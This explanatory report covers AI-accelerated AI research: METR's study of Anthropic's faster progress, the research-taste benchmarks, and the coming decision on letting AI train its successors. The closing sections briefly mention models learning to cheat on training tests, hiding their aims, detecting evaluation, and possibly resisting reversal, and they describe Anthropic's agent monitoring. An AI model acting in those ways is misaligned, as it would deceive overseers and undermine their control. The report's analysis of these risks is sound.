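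*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study from P-Zero Research, outside Anthropic, avoided this problem by having models' ideas carried out. The test has eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, and a separate coding agent does all the programming. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers also gave 24 human experts the same budget and coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

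They define experimental taste as efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 had an estimated 2.3 times the taste of an expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

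The quality of the final results relative to the expert's has improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows as an attempt goes on. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score halfway through, which counts as a twofold gain in efficiency.

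Models were also worse than people at deciding whether a result was real. The best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

None of the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the problems may not require invention. The models also seemed to depend on a clear score, which is more worrying. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the score.

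Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because real AI research uses far more chips and has less convenient measures of success. Their test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that choice by showing models two proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The correct answers came from experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In all 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers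 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert.

Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts at a test of this size, so even Fable 5's score was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it is not fully independent, but the company had no obvious reason to want this result.

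The tests give different results partly because they use different standards. In TasteVal, a model can try an idea, see the score and correct its course, and its performance is scored automatically. In TASTE, it has to judge a proposal before anyone has done the work, and it is scored on whether it agrees with human researchers. The researchers may be wrong, and estimated agreement among them was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the assigned question. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. To find out whether the models or the researchers had better taste, someone would have to carry out both proposals in many of these pairs and compare the findings.

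## How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Even an AI with excellent research taste might not make a company's models improve much faster, because testing its ideas would require chips and part of each new model's advantage comes from a larger training run. The most direct evidence about the feedback loop is therefore how fast the models improve, which METR tried to measure in its November 2026 study of Anthropic.

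### Uplift, research speed and capability gain

Discussions of AI at Anthropic often mix up three quantities.

- Uplift measures the gain in one person's output.
- Research speed is how quickly the company finds better algorithms.
- The rate of capability gain is how quickly the models improve, through better algorithms and larger training runs together. Dividing the current rate by an earlier one gives the acceleration factor.

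A large uplift in people's output may bring only a small acceleration in research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, assumes for simplicity that labour and experiment compute matter equally to research. On that assumption, if compute stays on its previous trend, research speed rises with the square root of uplift, so people who produce four times as much would find better algorithms only twice as fast.

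The gain shrinks again when training compute is included. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency and training compute each used to double once a year, so effective compute doubled twice a year. If research becomes 1.41 times as fast and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, effective compute doubles 2.41 times a year, or 1.21 times as often as before. The table repeats the calculation for other uplifts.

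| Uplift | Research speed | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 2.83 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 2.23 |

Kwa derived an uplift of 2.83 from the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. By this calculation, the extra code makes the models improve only about a third faster.

The uplift needed to double the rate of capability gain depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If their share was 80% instead of half, an uplift of about five would be enough. Kaplan has said that algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth, which suggests the lower uplift.

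The table also describes only the start of an acceleration. Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas faster, so each improvement takes more work than the last. At the old pace, hiring and additional chips made up for this. Cotra argues that uplift has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace without adding chips more quickly.

### The factor-of-two threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that automates research. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives two ways to reach it, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November, Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was close to this.

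The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years used to bring. The policy sets several conditions for this.

- The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more compute would not count.
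- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, so the company does not have to wait for it to happen. The policy also distinguishes doubling the pace from doubling productivity. In the table above, doubling the pace takes an uplift of nine.

The baseline is hard to determine. Anthropic said in August that it was fairly confident the speedup of 2025 came from factors other than AI. If that faster pace lasted long enough to count as the fastest extended progress without AI, it would be the baseline, and the company would have to double it to reach the threshold. If it didn't, the baseline would be the slower pace of 2024 and early 2025, and the threshold would be much closer.

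### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's objections

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but thought Anthropic had not given enough evidence for it.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a staff survey on how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Its own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

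METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation, and this objection proved more important. A model that cannot replace researchers may still help them enough to double their pace, and a test for full replacement would miss that.

By its next review, METR was checking Anthropic against the updated threshold for automated AI research listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It also wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

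The private version, which METR read, was even less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

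METR's point is fair. A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so the figures could not show whether Anthropic was above or below two. "Less than two" accurately described the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a figure like 1.3.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

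### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the review alongside a much broader study. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR says it also saw forecasts for a future model and calls its access to internal data unprecedented. However, the team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

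METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor way to follow progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch's index avoids this problem by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

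1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared in this way, as long as other models took both tests.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart and gives the recent trend as 29 AECI points a year. METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year. In other words, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in twelve months.

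The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which covers chance variation in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ran from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The chart is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but not enough to tell whether the pace has doubled.

Including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

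Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, which means the best models get nearly everything right. In the formula above, going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few lucky answers near the top of the scale can move the index a lot. Mistakes in an answer key instead limit how far the index can rise, because even a perfect model would lose points on those questions.

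AECI may also not capture some abilities that matter for research. The August report described an internal system, Model 2, as a noticeable improvement over Claude Mythos 5 for the company's own work, but it scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates that gap with about a month of progress and guesses that the index understates the difference.

### A jump or a faster trend

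A single large jump in capability can look like a faster trend when there are only a few data points. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, which makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz grants that one could argue this from the public models alone.

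dprkay found that a mixture of the two also fits well. In that version, Mythos brought a substantial jump, and the models after it improved 1.63 times as fast as those before. This matters for any forecast, because a jump happens once while a faster trend continues. At 1.63 times the old rate, the next year would bring about 25 AECI points instead of 29.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this judgment is substantially uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would account for a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

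The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests instead that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because of the same change in training methods that sped up OpenAI's a year earlier. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress showed no similar change until late 2025.

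Epoch AI's findings support the first part of this account. It found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of the four capability measures it studied, and reasoning models appear to be the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, some of Anthropic's rise was catching up with other developers, which would help explain why the factor falls to 1.4 when all developers are included.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The dispute is about why the pace stayed high. Anthropic believed in August that its AI models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going, and METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026. Although the gains from a new training method might well run out quickly, OpenAI's progress stayed at its new, faster rate after 2024 without much help from AI agents, which suggests that a change in method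 can be enough to sustain the pace.

If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's trend should keep getting steeper in 2027 as the models improve, and OpenAI should show a second acceleration as its agents reach the same level. If a change in training caused it, Anthropic's trend should keep its current slope in 2027.

The 80% also depends on how one counts the additional chips. Tadepalli counts extra research compute separately and calculates that AI's share is below half. If that is right, AI alone would account for a factor of less than 1.45.

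### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's study that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still say that material was redacted and describe its subjects, which include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

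The redactions weaken some of METR's conclusions more than others. The AECI chart is public, so outsiders can analyse it, as dprkay did. But METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI are mostly missing, as is its analysis of several specific bottlenecks, though METR did report seeing none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. On these two points, the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal, as METR acknowledges.

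Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence could therefore make METR more confident without settling the question.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to AI companies by criticising redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion about that.

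### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR did this work, and US law requires companies doing so to describe the risks to their business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and Zinner compares it with two later versions.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for a doubled pace. By 10 November it had decided it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

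The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later statement, which is about the direction of the whole company rather than a single model.

Deciding based on expectations has an advantage because much of the evidence for acceleration is, in the filing's words, "derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research that caused it. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not describe.

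A company has reasons both to overstate and to understate such a risk in a share offering. Investors may sue if it omits something, and some will see a doubled pace of progress as good news. The filing is stronger evidence of what Anthropic's management believed than a blog post would be, but it adds no data on whether they were right.

Under the policy, Anthropic then intends to record all critical AI development activity, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to look for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. As of the November filing, Anthropic was still evaluating what meeting the threshold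 would mean in practice.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Four days before Anthropic said the threshold had been crossed, Cotra thought it already had been. She called METR's study the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years because of what the doubled pace implies about the people responsible for it.

She first works backwards from capability to uplift. For AI to double the rate of capability gain while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Squaring those figures gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Since easy ideas have been running out faster for months, she thinks the uplift needed today may be about 10, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day.

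She adds that if the acceleration compounds, with each better model raising the uplift further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple model shows how much depends on the compounding. Suppose superintelligence is *G* years of progress away at the old rate, the current pace is *v* times the old one, and the pace doubles with every *k* years' worth of progress. The wait in years is then

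*k*/(*v* ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*G*/*k*))

The table uses illustrative values, with a current pace of twice the old rate.

| Distance at the old rate | Pace stays at 2 | Pace doubles every 4 years' worth | Pace doubles every 2 years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |

How long superintelligence takes to reach depends almost entirely on how far away it is, unless progress compounds strongly, in which case the distance hardly matters. But METR's data cover only about one doubling of the pace of progress. That is too little to reliably estimate how often the pace doubles, particularly when part of the change may have come from a new training method. Compounding can also continue with a fixed supply of chips only if the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself,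 and the available estimates don't settle whether it is.

The uplift of ten is another weak point. Cotra notes that it is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. In March the median had been four. Adjusting the new figure for the errors that METR found in its 2025 trial, by the same two rough methods as before, gives an uplift of 2 to 8. By the first table's method, the models would then improve 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast, and the lower figure would leave most of the acceleration unexplained. The technical workers that METR surveyed in the spring, at Anthropic and elsewhere, expected AI to make their work only 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

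By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift also requires that the work AI does not speed up took at most a tenth of a researcher's original working time. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". People might still be ten times as productive while supervising every important step, but reading, discussing and deciding would have to become much faster.

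Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the study shows that more capable models add much more research labour than he had believed. He considers it much weaker evidence for another part of the feedback loop, that labour can keep substituting for compute. The doubled pace counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but writes that it "could still go either way".

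The AI Futures Project, known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, drew a stronger conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's study to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast and is about five months ahead of their scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, AI reaches that level when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

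Only some of their estimates assume that the acceleration compounds. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date before the end of 2027, and extending the staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, which includes compounding, gives February 2027. Forecasts can therefore be short without Cotra's strongest assumption, but these two still depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic staff's self-reports.

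Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. A surprise this large is a reason to revise the forecasting model, but also to wait for more data before trusting the measurement. The group calls its analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

Superintelligence also requires more than high scores on well-specified tasks. AECI measures the kind of work at which models have improved fastest. METR is uncertain how far those gains carry over to the kind of real work where Epoch found models still fell short. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems and judging results than they do on the index, Cotra's extrapolation would reach superhuman benchmark scores well before superintelligence.

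## The decision on letting AI train its successors, 2027 to 2030

If AI keeps taking over AI research, companies may eventually be able to leave the research entirely to AI. Kaplan told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, whether to allow this.

### What Kaplan said

Landymore's article for the news site Futurism, *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment*, describes the interview. His full headline includes the claim that this moment "could doom us all", which is stronger than anything he quotes from Kaplan. Kaplan called the choice "an extremely high-stakes decision" and "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do". Landymore also attributes the phrase "ultimate risk" to him, but doesn't quote the full sentence.

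Kaplan meant AI that improves without human intervention and makes large leaps in ability, not distillation, in which companies already use a large model to train a smaller one. This could lead to scientific and medical advances, or people could lose control of AI and no longer know what it was doing. He was optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests. He accepted that progress might stop at today's level but did not expect it to.

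Anthropic's June 2026 report adds the danger of misuse, such as surveillance of whole populations or propaganda tailored to each person. It describes these as possible even while people still direct AI research.

Kaplan's claim combines five assumptions.

1. AI will be able to train a better successor by itself between 2027 and 2030.
2. People will recognise the moment when they have to choose.
3. Humanity will make the choice, not a few companies.
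4. It will be possible to refuse.
5. The choice will be hard to undo.

### Whether AI will be able to do it in time

The most detailed argument that AI will be able to train its successors comes from Kaplan's colleague Clark. In *Import AI 455*, his newsletter of 4 May 2026, Clark (2026) gave a probability of about 60% that a leading model would be able to train its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. He thought a smaller model might do it as a demonstration within a year or two.

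Clark relied mainly on public data, so outsiders can check his reasoning. He cited rapid progress by AI systems on tests of the skills that AI developers use.

| Test | Task | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix real software bugs | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published results from a paper's code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
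| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

Models did less well on PostTrainBench, which measures their ability to improve small models through further training. The best scored 25% to 28%, while versions of the small models trained by human experts scored 51%.

Clark concluded that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He was less sure about research. He did not think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but he argued that it might not need to, a point he and Favaro made again in June. He put his main estimate at 2028 instead of 2027 because he thought some creativity would still be necessary.

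That doubt is weaker now than it was in May. Clark had seen only "suggestive" signs of creativity in mathematics, and Claude has since helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But there is less evidence of creativity in AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. With that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

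Models therefore get about half of the human result when they can apply known methods, and much less when they have to invent a new one. However, the invention test used a single technique. Researchers also publish their successes more often than their failures, so a typical human team with the same budget might have fallen well short too.

Other evidence points to a later date. Hong found in November that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee. A reply to Clark, *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, puts the chance by 2028 at under 10%, though it says it is possible by 2036. It predicts that the bottlenecks and the places where people have to step in will shift every few months. Landymore notes that some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, doubt that language models can ever become as capable as Kaplan fears.

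Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that a different definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years. She counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its pace. Her much easier milestone, "adequacy", is reached when AI could make any progress at all without people.

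An AI that slowly trained a slightly better successor from a known recipe might meet Clark's definition. But no company would want to dismiss its staff if doing so would still cut the pace by 95%. Companies would become seriously tempted near Cotra's stricter milestone, and most tempted once people were slowing the work down. The decision Kaplan describes could therefore come years after Clark's forecast comes true.

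Anthropic's leaders give broadly compatible dates. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation. The June report was more cautious and dated this stage "20XX?" on its timeline. These forecasters work together and see much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support to any one forecast.

If AI has not trained a successor by the end of 2027, Clark's numbers imply a 43% chance that it will do so in 2028 (0.3/0.7). The same yearly chance in 2029 and 2030, the second half of Kaplan's window, would bring the total chance by the end of 2030 to 87%. But Clark wrote that failure to do this by the end of 2028 would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current technology that people would have to overcome. In that case, the chance for the next two years should be much lower, and the decision could slip well beyond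 2030.

### Whether there will be a moment of choice

A company could hand over its research gradually, without ever deciding to let AI train its successor. Consider three stages.

- **People direct.** AI writes most of the code, while people choose the research directions.
- **People approve.** AI proposes and runs the experiments, and people approve each large training run.
- **People audit.** AI does all the work, including starting the runs, and people inspect some of it afterwards.

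At the last stage, the company has clearly let AI train its successors. The people who approve training runs can still formally veto them, but the value of that veto depends on how much they understand. Anthropic's report imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If they did the work of 10,000, each person would have less than five minutes in an eight-hour day to check what was once a full day's work for one employee. At 100,000, they would have about 29 seconds. They would have to rely on summaries written by AI. The company might then have made the real decision earlier, when it stopped giving staff enough time to find reasons to reject a run.

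By its own figures, Anthropic is between the first two stages. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic took about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July, grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, and rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

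Epoch AI's scale divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one. One Claude model studied how each task was done and another assigned the rating, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. A company can move a long way towards full automation on such a scale without any single task marking the point at which it decides to let AI train its successors.

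Part of the auditing stage is also already in place. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and sends around 50 of the most urgent, or roughly one in 2,000, to human reviewers. A separate system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than one billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. Sending people only the most urgent records may be a sensible use of scarce human attention, but it means people already depend on AI to decide what they look at.

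Delegation can also reduce people's ability to take the work back. One employee quoted in Anthropic's report described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If that became normal, a company might have the authority to return to human-led research but lack people who could do it.

The start of a full-size training run is still a natural point for a decision, because the run can cost tens of millions of dollars or more and someone has to commit the chips. A company or government could require people to understand and approve the main changes before each run. The rule would also have to cover reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability after pretraining. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.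 Unless someone answers these questions in advance, developers could delegate the work to AI without ever deciding whether they should.

### Who would decide, and whether they could refuse

Kaplan describes the choice as humanity's, but companies control the chips, the models and most of the evidence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. An AI that trained its successor would still use a company's computers and money, so that company's managers would be responsible for letting it happen.

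The public would also find it hard to judge whether the time had come. METR studied Anthropic from the inside, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. This would help if the evaluators could publish enough for others to check their findings.

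Governments and campaigners have begun to seek a role in the decision. In September 2026, several heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI models. Replying for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, Brakel (2026) argued in *We must pressure AI companies* that companies must immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement (RSI). AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), written with two other groups, urged countries meeting at the United Nations to limit it. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that US Congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. As of early December, however, the decision still lay mostly with the companies.

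Clark wants the people who would make the decision to practise first. The Anthropic Institute's research agenda, which Axios saw in May, includes the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, an exercise that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. Clark compares the problem to the Cold War, when rival nations found ways to talk about a technology that threatened them both.

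Humanity can refuse to let AI train its successors only if every capable developer refuses. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse is 73% with three developers (0.9³) and 35% with ten. An agreement could improve these odds, because each developer would be more willing to refuse if the others did. But Anthropic notes in its report that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

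Better algorithms make refusal harder, since each improvement lets more organisations afford a model of a given ability. Getting three companies to refuse in 2027 is probably easier than getting ten to refuse in 2030. Whether refusal will be possible, as Kaplan assumes, therefore depends partly on how early people try.

### Whether the choice could be undone

A company that disliked the results of letting AI train its successor could, in the simplest sense, reverse the decision by stopping the training run, deleting the new model and going back to the last one that people had built. Reversal becomes harder if people no longer understand how to build models, if customers and governments depend on the new model, or if someone has copied it. Reversal could become impossible if the AI resisted.

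The speed of improvement also affects whether regulators can keep up. Suppose again that the first successor takes 12 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A regulator who needs six months to examine a model would start on the first at month 12 and finish at month 18, just as the second was ready. By the time the regulator finished examining the second, at month 24, AI would have built every later generation. If every generation instead took 12 months, the regulator would finish examining each model six months before the next was ready.

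Clark worries about errors that accumulate over generations. If a method for keeping AI aligned with human intentions works with probability *a* in each generation, the chance that it works in all *n* generations is *a*ⁿ. With *a* = 99.9%, this chance falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

The formula assumes that nobody repairs faults. If checks caught and fixed nine out of ten failures, the chance after 500 generations would still be 95%. But one undetected failure could weaken the checks on the next generation, so failures would become more likely over time. Clark warns that if AI sets more of the research agenda for its own training, people may not understand the new methods well enough to judge them.

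### Arguments for and against crossing the line

One reason to let AI train its successors is that it could speed up medical research, since Anthropic expects such AI to be good at other sciences too. Clark told Axios that these systems would still need companies to steer them towards very hard problems like cancer. If better AI brought an effective treatment forward by even a year, it could save many lives, so delaying such AI could also do harm.

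Defence is another reason to keep improving AI. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws. A country or company that stopped improving its AI might be unable to protect itself from attackers who kept improving theirs.

AI could also help with its own safety by finding solutions that people have missed. Anthropic suggests that models might even be wise enough to stop development if they found none. If human researchers are too few or too slow to solve the problem in time, leaving the work to them might be riskier than giving it to AI.

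These are good arguments for using AI in research, but weaker ones for removing people from it. Claude found the software flaws while people were still directing its development, and Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them. In the safety experiment that Claude agents ran, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. In medicine, new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials, even with better AI models.

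The extra benefit of full autonomy depends on how much people slow AI development. Suppose the work that only people can do used to take 5% of development time. By Amdahl's law, progress can then be at most 20 times as fast while people stay involved. Removing them would lift that limit, but would gain little if a shortage of chips already held progress to five times the old pace. Full autonomy would bring the largest benefits if chips were not a serious limit, but AI would then also improve fastest, leaving people the least time to notice a fault.

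The main argument against letting AI train its successors is that nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether an AI can be trusted to do this. Clark notes that cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to pass a training test, so training can teach it to cheat. A model may also hide its real aims, and models can often tell when people are testing them. AI judges could help, but in the TASTE study even the best model was barely better than chance at picking the safety proposals that experienced researchers preferred.

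Clark also expects political conflict over the benefits of AI. He doubts that markets would direct scarce AI to where it would do the most good, and foresees companies with many computers and few employees. Such companies could be very productive while leaving most people with less income and influence. Kaplan asked whether AI would let people "continue to have agency over their lives".

On balance, the case for waiting is stronger as long as people can still direct the research without slowing it much. It would be weaker if human direction became the main obstacle to urgent work, or if developers had good evidence that their models remained trustworthy over several generations. A developer might also go ahead because it believed a less careful rival was about to, but that reason is more troubling because every developer could believe the same about the others.

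### What would show the dates to be wrong

The 2027 to 2030 window starts too late if a company lets AI train a leading model without human direction before 2027. There is no public sign of this, but a company could do it privately. If people are still doing essential research at the end of 2030, the window will have closed too early. Clark's forecast has an earlier deadline, the end of 2028, but a single miss would not refute a 60% probability.

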